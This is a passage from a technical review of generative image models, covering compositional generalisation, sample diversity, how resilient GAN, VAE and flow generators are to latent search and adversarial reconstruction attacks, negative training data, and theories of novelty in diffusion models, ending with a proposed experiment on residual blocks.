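The choice of training combinations mattered more than their number. In another run, the researchers again used four combinations that included every shape, colour and size, but the only small objects were triangles. This training set was as diverse as the earlier one if diversity is measured by counting combinations, yet when the researchers asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this, and in some cases the model lost combinations it had already learned.

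The number of training examples also had some effect. When the researchers varied the number of large blue circles in the training set, about ten were enough for the model to learn to change colour, but it needed more to learn to change shape. On photographs of faces from CelebA, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties, new combinations again tended to appear in order of their distance from the training set, with one exception.

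This model produced new combinations after training on four, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models needed about 100. The figures aren't comparable, because this model was trained with labels, which indicate which properties can vary separately, and theirs were not. Training without labels also doesn't reward a model for producing a missing combination. If the training set contains no blue triangles, a generator that never draws one has fitted the data correctly.

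Okawa and colleagues describe their model as first memorising the training data and then generalising. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, report something like the reverse. As training continues, the loss on held-out data keeps falling while the samples become unusually similar to individual training examples. They attribute this to networks learning coarse structure first, which depends little on which examples are in the training set, and then fine detail, which depends on them more. Both descriptions can be right if a model combines a familiar shape and colour in a new way but copies the fine detail from one example. Counting combinations would not detect this copying.

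### Samples vary less than the data

A generator can produce new combinations and still be less varied overall than its training data. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, compared samples from published models with real images using the Vendi score. To compute it for n images, make an n × n table of how similar each pair is, with 1 for identical images, and divide it by n. The eigenvalues λᵢ of this table add up to 1, and the score is

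exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

A set of n copies of one image scores 1, and n images with nothing in common score n. The similarities here come from the features of DINOv2, a network trained on photographs.

| Dataset | Real images | Most varied model | Least varied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2,534 | 2,280 (diffusion) | 1,655 (BigGAN) |
| FFHQ faces | 513 | 344 (StyleGAN-XL) | 153 (VAE) |
| Bedrooms | 275 | 239 (diffusion) | 197 (StyleGAN) |

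The real images scored higher than every model on all three datasets. The Vendi score measures variety, not novelty, so a program that returned random training images would score very well.

Farnia and colleagues suggest that finite training sets contribute to the gap. They prove that the expected logarithm of the score rises or stays the same as the number of images grows. A training set therefore tends to look less varied than the population it came from, and a model fitted to it may be less varied too. In their experiments, StyleGAN-XL scored 2,203 after training on all of ImageNet, 1,432 after training on half and 255 after training on a tenth. For a latent diffusion model of faces, the score fell from 295 with the full dataset to 261 with half and 170 with a quarter.

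The theorem can't account for a drop as large as the one from 2,203 to 255. The researchers compute the score on at most 20,000 images, and 20,000 random draws from a training subset of 100,000 would give about 18,000 different images. If the subset was random, a program that merely copied it would score nearly as high as the real data, but StyleGAN-XL scored about a tenth of that. Most of the loss must come from how the GAN trains on a small dataset, and Farnia and colleagues note that it failed to reproduce enough of its training images to recover their diversity.

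The sampling method also affects variety. DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, scored 604, while real images scored 1,748. Steering each sample away from earlier ones as it formed raised the model's score to 751 and brought the samples closer to the real data on a standard distance measure. The trained model could evidently produce more variety than it did under ordinary sampling.

These runs are consistent with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who saw no effect from halving the number of images. Their training sets had at least 100,000 images of at most a few hundred combinations, so half the images still covered every combination. Half of ImageNet has fewer distinct animals, poses and backgrounds than the full set, so shrinking it also reduces its variety.

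A model can also change how often familiar features appear. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) compared how often attributes appear in training data and in samples, for photographs of faces and of clothing. The shifts were small overall, but larger for BigGAN and small diffusion models than for large diffusion models with similar image-quality scores. A rare attribute can therefore become somewhat more or less common in the samples even if the model produces nothing new.

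### Propellers and zeolites

Engineers and chemists want new outputs that work, and they normally tell the model what they need. Their tests are therefore closer to Okawa and colleagues' experiments with labelled pictures than to unprompted sampling, although random noise still produces the variation between proposals.

In *AI-Driven Performance-to-Design Generation and Optimization of Marine Propellers*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose a propeller shape for a required thrust, efficiency, diameter and number of blades. They described each shape by 162 numbers, such as the width and pitch of the blade at 27 distances from the hub. Real designs are scarce, so they generated more than 20,000 artificial ones. To make them, they found the main directions in which a set of expert designs varies and picked random points along those directions. They then simulated how each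 resulting propeller would perform.

This dataset shows that a training set can grow without becoming more varied. Every artificial design mixes patterns from the expert designs, except in blade count and diameter, which the researchers set separately. Making 200,000 artificial propellers would fill the same space more densely without adding a new direction of variation. Testing whether a model does more than blend known designs would therefore require a propeller family from outside that space.

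Chen and colleagues found that a latent diffusion model gave more varied designs for the same requirements than a VAE did. Running diffusion directly on the 162 numbers gave blades whose width and pitch changed irregularly along their length. Compressing the designs first made the shapes more coherent, probably because the decoder had learned only smooth ones. The smaller latent space seems to have removed unwanted novelty, but the direct model also used a different network, which may explain some of the difference.

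In *DiffSyn* (2025), Pan, Kwon and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 23,961 published recipes for zeolites, which are porous crystals that chemists use as catalysts and filters. The model takes the desired crystal structure and an organic molecule that acts as a template for the pores, and it returns the proportions of the ingredients and conditions such as temperature and time. The dataset covers 233 structures and 921 template molecules.

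The main test uses pairs of structure and template absent from training. A pair can be new even when its structure and template each appear in other recipes, so success may come from recombination. DiffSyn's recipes were the closest to the published ones, with a distance over 25% smaller than that of the next best method, a VAE. For one structure, the published recipes form two groups. A GAN produced only one group, a VAE and a flow produced both along with many false recipes, and DiffSyn matched the real distribution best. This comparison is evidence about the effect of model type, but it doesn't show how much the variety of the recipes matters.

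Pan and colleagues also tested DiffSyn's recipes in the laboratory. They used them to make a zeolite called UFI with a silicon-to-aluminium ratio of 19.0, the highest recorded for that zeolite. They expect the higher ratio to make it more stable when heated. The chemists chose this known crystal structure, and DiffSyn generated a new recipe for it.

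## Whether loss functions and architectural blocks make a generator more resilient

Pasquini and colleagues report at the end of their 2019 paper that some generators resisted latent search even after training on CIFAR-10, the most varied of the three training sets. Data diversity and latent dimension don't readily explain this. The generators were GANs with a non-saturating loss and a ResNet architecture, which consists of residual blocks, and the researchers conjecture that the architecture caused the resistance. If so, a designer could make a generator more resilient without narrowing its training data or reducing its latent dimension. But they report no error figures for these generators, and several other features could explain the resistance.

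### The non-saturating loss and the residual block

In the original GAN loss, the generator minimises log(1 − D), where D is the probability the discriminator gives that a generated image is real. The non-saturating loss replaces this with −log D. Both losses fall as D rises, so they rank outputs the same way, but their slopes differ. If the discriminator computes D from a raw score s as 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the slope with respect to s is −D for the original loss and −(1 − D) for the non-saturating one. When the discriminator gives an image a 1% chance of being real, the non-saturating loss is 99 times as steep, so the generator can keep learning while its images are still bad.

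Two other common losses let the discriminator output any number instead of a probability. Each entry below is averaged over real images x and random latent vectors z:

| Loss | Discriminator minimises | Generator minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −log D(x) − log(1 − D(G(z))) | log(1 − D(G(z))) |
| Non-saturating | −log D(x) − log(1 − D(G(z))) | −log D(G(z)) |
| Wasserstein | −D(x) + D(G(z)) | −D(G(z)) |
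| Least squares | (D(x) − 1)² + D(G(z))² | (D(G(z)) − 1)² |

Pasquini and colleagues give the original loss when they describe GANs, but DCGAN code usually uses the non-saturating loss. The resistant generators may therefore have had the same loss as the DCGANs that reproduced foreign images.

A residual block sends its input x along two paths and adds the results:

output = S(x) + F(x)

The path S is a shortcut with little processing, and F does most of the processing. Theory gives no obvious reason why a shortcut should reduce the range of outputs a generator can produce. In one dimension, if S(x) = x and F stays between −c and c, then S(x) + F(x) runs continuously from minus to plus infinity and so takes every value. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem about blocks that can produce every output extends this kind of result to many dimensions, but it does not cover the blocks in a ResNet GAN,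 which enlarge the image as they process it.

### What the comparison study varied

The resistant generators follow designs that Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) compared in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*. They trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and on images of bedrooms and celebrity faces. The study covered the non-saturating, Wasserstein and least-squares losses, along with several ways of regularizing or normalizing the discriminator. It used two architectures, a ResNet and a DCGAN variant without shortcut connections called SNDCGAN.

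Testing every combination would have taken too much computing, so the study varied one feature at a time. For each choice, it tried 24 training settings from earlier papers and up to 240 more that an automatic search proposed. The non-saturating loss worked well across datasets, and both architectures reached similar sample quality. The study measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of random samples, so it provides no evidence about which foreign images the generators can reach.

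The two architectures differ in more than their shortcuts. For CIFAR-10, the ResNet first expands the latent vector to 4,096 numbers, while SNDCGAN expands it to 8,192. The ResNet also has more layers and smaller convolution windows. Any of these differences might affect a latent search.

Normalisation might also make a generator more resilient. Spectral normalisation usually improved sample quality in the study. It divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. Because it doesn't normalise the generator's matrices, it can affect the range of outputs the generator can produce only by changing what the generator learns.

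A short latent vector is a less likely explanation for the resistant generators' higher error. Both architectures use 128 latent dimensions, and interpolating between the 2019 results suggests that an ordinary DCGAN of that size, trained on CIFAR-10, would reproduce foreign images with an MSE of about 0.009. If the resistant generators kept 128 dimensions, something else must have raised their error.

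BigGAN also consists of residual blocks, and in the experiments of Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues, the complete network reproduced everyday photographs badly. This is consistent with the conjecture, but BigGAN's small input could also explain the poor result, since each photograph had 786,432 numbers and the network's ordinary input has only a few hundred.

### A weak search can look like resilience

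The generator may also have been able to produce the targets even if the search did not find the right inputs. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a related problem in attacks that look for small changes to an autoencoder's input that distort its output as much as possible. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's weights in turn, so a layer that shrinks certain directions almost to zero also removes most of the gradient along them. The attack then stalls, and the autoencoder appears more robust than it is.

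Their remedy, called GRILL, adds up the distortions δ₁, δ₂ and so on at the hidden layers and multiplies the sum by the distortion δ of the output:

δ · (δ₁ + δ₂ + … )

By the product rule, the gradient of this expression contains the hidden layers' gradients weighted by δ. These gradients can still guide the attack when the output's gradient has nearly vanished. GRILL found more damaging inputs than existing methods across five autoencoders, so tests using those methods had overstated the autoencoders' robustness.

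This remedy can't be applied directly to latent search, because a target picture doesn't supply hidden-layer values to match. It is also unclear whether ResNet generators have vanishing gradients. Shortcuts generally help gradients pass through a network, and Pasquini and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps so that a uniformly small gradient does little harm. The gradient could still be very uneven, or the search could get stuck in poor local minima. Without a test on targets that the generators can certainly produce, the 2019 remark is evidence only that one search method failed.

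### Training corrects only the inputs it draws

A GAN's loss can penalise a foreign image directly only if training draws a latent vector that produces it. In Kurach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the generator received at most 12.8 million latent vectors, in batches of 64 over 200,000 updates. If the latent vectors that produce handwritten digits had a total probability of one in a billion, the chance of drawing one during training would be about 1.3%. The discriminator would then have to recognise the digit as fake, although it had probably never been trained on one.

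Training can still affect other inputs indirectly, because all inputs share the same weights. Changing the loss might therefore change which outputs a search can reach, but none of the losses in the table is designed to do that. Pasquini and colleagues used a Progressive GAN design for their face-to-digit demonstration. That design is normally trained with a Wasserstein loss, so this loss does not seem to be a reliable defence.

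Flows use maximum likelihood, which minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training images, where p is the model's probability density. Since the total probability is fixed at 1, raising the density around training images lowers it elsewhere, including around foreign images that the model never generates during training.

This pressure is weak, however. Suppose a model moves a share δ of its probability to foreign images and scales down the rest evenly. Each training image then costs an extra

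−log₂(1 − δ)

bits. Even if half of all samples became foreign, the extra cost would be just one bit per image. Glow's score of 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 amounts to about 10,600 bits per image, so the loss would barely change. Leaving out some of the training images would cost far more, because their density would fall towards zero. GANs have the opposite weakness, since they can drop part of the data without a comparable penalty.

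Neither the likelihood loss used to train a flow nor the adversarial loss used to train a GAN limits by itself which images the model can produce. A flow can produce every image, even one to which it assigns very low density, and a GAN can produce out-of-distribution images from parts of latent space that are never sampled during training.

### Stronger regularisation in VAEs

A VAE's loss function includes a KL divergence term that limits how much information the latent vector can carry about an image. The term measures how far the encoder's distribution for that image departs from the prior. A β-VAE multiplies it by an adjustable number β, usually above 1, which makes the encodings noisier. The decoder must then produce similar images for neighbouring latent vectors.

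Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) tested whether this makes forced reconstructions harder, in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*. An attacker adds a small distortion d to an image x so that the VAE reconstructs a different target image x_t. The usual attack minimises

KL(q(z | x + d) ‖ q(z | x_t)) + λ‖d‖

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for x, and λ sets the penalty on large distortions.

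Raising β blurs the reconstructions, so Willetts and colleagues mainly used a narrower penalty on total correlation, which measures how strongly the latent coordinates depend on one another across the dataset. Their Seatbelt-VAE combines this penalty with several layers of latent variables, all of which feed into the decoder. For chairs and 3D faces, the strongest penalties raised the attacker's final loss on this model by a factor of about ten million, but the negative log-likelihood of the target image, which relates more directly to the output, only doubled.

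Classifier accuracy gives a more practical measure of the damage. The researchers attacked each VAE with targets from another class and asked a convolutional classifier to label the reconstructions:

| Model | House numbers, before attack | After attack | CIFAR-10, before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 67% | 13% | 44% | 7% |
| Total-correlation penalty | 64% | 36% | 42% | 32% |
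| Seatbelt-VAE | 67% | 41% | 41% | 34% |

On this measure, most of the gain comes from the penalty, and the extra layers contribute less. Accuracy before an attack hardly changes, but reconstructions lose visual quality as the penalty rises. The Seatbelt-VAE loses less quality than the single-layer model and preserves facial identity better.

Varying the latent dimension from 4 to 128 had little effect on the attacks. A longer latent vector helped the search in the GAN experiments, but the two results don't conflict. In the VAE attacks, the attacker adjusts pixels, and the target comes from the same dataset as the training images, so the VAE already has a suitable encoding for it.

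In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) derive a bound that explains why noise helps. Let R be the largest distortion for which the reconstruction still lands, more often than not, within a chosen distance of its original position. To a first approximation,

R ≥ σ · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation of the encoder's noise, ‖J‖ measures how steeply the encoding changes with the image, and p is the probability that an undistorted image's reconstruction lands within the chosen distance. The term Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard Gaussian number falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, ‖J‖ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the VAE tolerates any distortion up to a length of 1.28, or about 0.05 per pixel when spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

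In their experiments, a larger β made the encoder noisier and less steep, and both changes raise the bound. But noise also lowers p, and once p falls below one half, the reconstructions are too unreliable for the bound to guarantee anything, even without an attack.

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) are less optimistic about these defences in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained β-VAEs on small pictures of clothing. Increasing β made the encoder more robust, as measured in latent space, but reconstructions of the attacked inputs still resembled the target more than the original.

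Raising β from 1 to 10 also made the model worse. The negative log-likelihood of test images rose from 233.9 to 250.6. The average KL term, an upper limit on how much information the latent vector carries about an image, fell from about 22 bits to 6. With so little information, the decoder cannot reproduce many details of any image, whether or not the image resembles the training data.

Kuzina and colleagues also attacked NVAE, a VAE with many latent layers, trained on faces. They altered images so that their encodings matched the target's in only the top few layers, which control the broad features of a face. With two layers, the attacked images had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Their reconstructions scored 0.65 against the target's reconstruction and 0.25 against the original's. When the attack tried to match eight layers, these scores were 0.42 and 0.46,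 so testing only the eight-layer attack would have made NVAE look resilient. The result shows that depth alone does not make a VAE resilient, but it does not refute the Seatbelt-VAE, because NVAE does not use the total-correlation penalty.

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues found in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) that a standard VAE does not consistently encode images that its own decoder generated. Training it to do so also made the encoder less sensitive to attacks.

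All these attacks go through the encoder. A latent search chooses the latent vector directly, so a more stable encoder gives no protection against it. A smoother decoder might help. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) limits the Lipschitz constants of both networks and finds larger robustness margins than in a standard VAE. By the covering argument, limiting the decoder's constant also restricts its range. But the limit has to be high enough for the decoder to cover the training images, and it may still allow foreign images between them. The VAE experiments therefore give a reason to test latent search on regularised decoders, but do not include that test.

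### Training with examples of what to avoid

A designer who knows which outputs are unwanted can include examples of them in training. In *Negative Data Augmentation*, Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021) gave a GAN's discriminator extra fake images, which they made by damaging real ones. If P is the distribution of these negative examples, the discriminator learns to tell real data from the mixture

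λG + (1 − λ)P

where G is the generator's distribution. In most experiments λ was 0.25, so the negatives had three times the weight of the generated images.

Sinha and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and network capacity, the best generator is still the one that matches the data exactly if no negative example could be a real image. This is because the discriminator can reject such negatives without rejecting any real images. With limited data, many imperfect generators fit about equally well, and the negatives can steer training away from some of them.

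They tested the method on BigGAN without class labels. These are the FID scores, where lower is better:

| Negative examples | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.64 | 22.19 | 38.14 | 26.80 |
| One image with its quarters shuffled | 12.61 | 19.72 | 37.24 | 23.94 |
| Halves of two images joined together | 13.97 | 20.99 | 37.17 | 26.08 |
| Two images blended together | 17.29 | 22.21 | 37.51 | 24.45 |

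Sample quality mostly improved, but the results depended on the choice of negatives. Using blended images as negatives made a class-conditional model of CIFAR-10 worse, raising its FID from 11.51 to 13.87. Noisy images made no useful difference to the unconditional model, which had an FID of 18.72. Mirror images made it much worse, with an FID of 124.32, because a mirrored photograph is usually still a good photograph and the discriminator learned to reject such images.

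FID does not count foreign samples, but another of their tests comes closer to doing so. It uses Zhao and colleagues' pictures of six dots. An ordinary GAN trained on these also generates pictures with other numbers of dots. When pictures of four, five and seven dots were added as negatives, the generated pictures concentrated on six. They report the same effect for scenes with two objects.

The benefit doesn't extend to every kind of foreign image. Sinha and colleagues used the discriminator of a CIFAR-10 model to detect images from other datasets, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffled negatives raised the average score over five datasets from 0.57 to 0.63 but lowered the score for house numbers from 0.75 to 0.61. *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) reports nearly perfect detection in most cases when the negatives came from another image dataset, and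 no benefit from random noise. These results concern detection rather than generation, but both studies suggest that useful negatives have to resemble real images in some respects.

Later work applies the idea to designs that must obey physical rules. In *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (2023), a GAN trained on 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid examples produced a sixth as many invalid samples as one trained on 16,000 valid examples. On a second problem, training on 4,000 valid and 1,000 invalid examples produced a fifth as many invalid samples as training on 16,000 valid ones. Adding more valid examples brought diminishing returns, so a few informative invalid examples can help more than a much larger number of valid ones.

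*Don't be so negative!* (2023) uses an automatic checker to label a diffusion model's own samples as valid or invalid. A classifier trained on those labels steers the model away from invalid samples, and the process repeats with the steered model. The tests included human movements, in which no part of the body may pass through the floor, and arrangements of vehicles, which may not overlap or leave the road. The share of violations fell towards zero with each round, while the probability of held-out valid examples stayed the same or rose. A rise makes sense because probability removed from invalid samples shifts to valid ones. If 10% of samples were invalid and their probability were spread over the valid ones in proportion to their existing density, every valid density would rise by about 11%.

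These experiments tested random sampling, so they don't show whether someone could still reach an invalid output by searching for it. The training mostly corrects outputs that the model produces by chance. To reduce the range of images the generator can produce, training would have to search the latent space for foreign images and penalise the inputs that produce them. This would take a lot of computation, and the generator might become resistant to that particular search while still being able to produce the images.

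### Networks that suit natural images before training

Some architectural blocks bias a generator towards natural images, regardless of its training data. A convolution computes each output value from a small window of its input and applies the same weights at every position. Stacking convolutions and enlarging the image between them tends to give neighbouring pixels similar values, as in most photographs.

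Untrained networks fitted to a single picture, such as Deep Image Prior and the Deep Decoder, rely on this tendency. Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues compared the Deep Decoder with a face GAN after generator surgery. The Deep Decoder did slightly better with few measurements and slightly worse with many. Its pictures were smoother and sometimes lost strands of hair or the numerals on a clock, while the GAN's were grainier but kept these details.

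A third method, IAGAN, started from the trained GAN and adjusted both its input and its weights. It had about 44 adjustable values for each value in the image, compared with less than one for the other two methods. It beat both by a fair margin, but because it could change the generator's weights, the comparison is weak evidence about resilience when the weights are fixed.

Convolutions therefore seem to make smooth, photograph-like images easier to fit and static harder. If so, they should make a generator less resilient to foreign photographs in particular. But the blocks alone are not enough when the weights stay fixed, since the StyleGAN with random weights did not reconstruct images well even with thousands of free inputs.

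### Coupling layers learn what pixels have in common

Flows offer a clearer case of a block that learns general features of images. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

b′ = b · exp(s(a)) + t(a)

where s and t are neural networks. Anyone who has a and b′ can recover b by recomputing s(a) and t(a), so the layer is invertible even though s and t are not.

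Training pushes the layer to predict b from a, because subtracting a good prediction leaves a small remainder, which the layer can then stretch to match the prior. If b contains the neighbours of the pixels in a, the prediction is easy for almost any photograph. For example, if two neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.97, predicting one from the other cuts its variance about 17-fold. For Gaussian values, that saves about two bits per predicted value, whether the picture shows a cat or a house number.

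Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn local correlations between pixels and transformations from images to latent vectors that are not specific to the subject of the training images. This helps explain why a flow trained on clothing assigns a higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing. When they changed the coupling layers to favour learning the content of the training images, the flow became better at detecting out-of-distribution images.

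An architectural change can therefore alter how a model ranks foreign images without making any of them unreachable, because the modified flow is still invertible. The researchers also found that the properties that let flows generate detailed images can make them worse at detecting foreign ones, so a designer may have to trade one for the other.

### New images from familiar patches

In diffusion models, the architecture may be what allows new images to appear in random samples at all. Suppose a diffusion model had learned its training task perfectly on a finite set of images x₁, x₂ and so on. With the noise level α from the earlier formulas, its best guess at the clean version of a noisy image x would be an average of the training images with weights proportional to

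exp(−‖x − √α · xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − α)))

As the noise disappears, nearly all the weight moves to the closest training image. The model would then only ever reproduce its training set.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) attribute the novelty of generated samples to two restrictions that convolutions impose. Locality means the network predicts each pixel from a limited patch around it. Translation equivariance means shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears.

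Under these restrictions, the best possible network computes a separate average for each pixel and compares only patches, which can come from any position in any training image. One part of the picture can then match a patch from one training image while a distant part matches a patch from another. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) describes the result as a kind of mosaic of the training data. If each of 16 regions could match any of 10 patches independently, there would be 10¹⁶ possible mosaics. The real number is lower because neighbouring patches have to fit together, but it still grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

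Kamb and Ganguli derived a formula for this ideal network and used it to predict the outputs of trained models. After they calibrated one setting that varies with the noise level, the formula accounted for a median of 94% to 96% of the variation (r²) on four datasets. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in purely convolutional models.

The theory describes sampling and is compatible with the proof that a deterministic sampler can reach almost every image, because the starting noise that leads to anything other than a mosaic may be extremely rare. It also suggests measuring data diversity more specifically, by the variety of local patches. Faces and cars may share many small patches of shading and edges but few large ones, so the patch size the network uses should affect how far its samples can depart from the training images.

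Most large image models also use attention, which lets each position draw on information from every other position. This removes the strict limit on distance, so the mosaic formula doesn't directly apply. *Origins of creativity in attention-based diffusion models* (2025) studies this case.

Another reply from 2025, *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*, by Lukoianov, Yuan, Solomon and Sitzmann, disputes where locality comes from and attributes it to the statistics of the data. A linear denoiser shows how this could happen. Even if it can use every pixel, it will rely mainly on nearby ones when trained on photographs, because these carry the most information about the pixel it is restoring. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) also connects the success of local denoisers to spatial locality in real data.

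The two explanations predict different results if someone rearranges the pixels of every training image in the same random order. This preserves all the information in the images but separates related pixels. If locality comes from the data, a fully connected network should learn the scrambled neighbourhoods as easily as the original ones. A convolutional network should do much worse, because its windows would contain mostly unrelated pixels.

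The theory also needs changes for discrete diffusion models, which generate sequences of symbols such as words. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends it to models whose noise replaces symbols with random ones. For models whose noise blanks out symbols, locality and equivariance were not enough to describe how the trained model generalises, so the researchers also needed assumptions about the architecture and the optimisation. They call the resulting theory heuristic.

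### An experiment to test the 2019 conjecture

To test whether residual blocks make a GAN resilient, researchers could train a generator for every combination of the suspected causes. Each generator should use one of three kinds of block: plain convolutional blocks, residual blocks, or the same residual blocks without their shortcuts. The last kind would separate the effect of the shortcuts from that of the extra layers and smaller windows.

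Generators with each kind of block would be trained with both the non-saturating and the Wasserstein loss, and with two restraints on the discriminator. Spectral normalisation and a penalty on steep gradients would be suitable restraints, because the Wasserstein loss requires a limit on the discriminator's steepness. Training each of the 12 combinations of block, loss and restraint five times from different random weights would produce 60 generators. All would use CIFAR-10 as the training set, 128 latent dimensions, a Gaussian prior, the same output layer and about the same number of weights.

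The researchers would then search every generator for the same foreign images, using many random starts and the same limits on the input. They would also need to test the search on images that each generator is known to be able to produce. For familiar images, they could use the generator's random samples. For unfamiliar ones, they could take its best attempts at the foreign images and search for those again from new starting points. If the search cannot recover these attempts, it is unreliable for unfamiliar images.

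If the residual generators had higher errors on foreign images under both losses and both restraints, and the search recovered the control targets equally well for all three kinds of block, the architecture would be the likely cause. If the search recovered the control targets less well for the residual generators, that would suggest the search was the cause. The researchers should also measure the error on held-out CIFAR-10 images. If that error rose as much as the error on foreign images, the residual generators would be worse at reproducing images of any kind.

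Each kind of block would appear in 20 generators. If retraining typically changed a generator's error by 1 dB, the difference between two kinds of block would have a standard error of about 0.3 dB. Raising the latent dimension from 100 to 512 improved the CIFAR-10 generators by 4.6 dB in 2019, so an architectural effect of similar size would be easy to detect.
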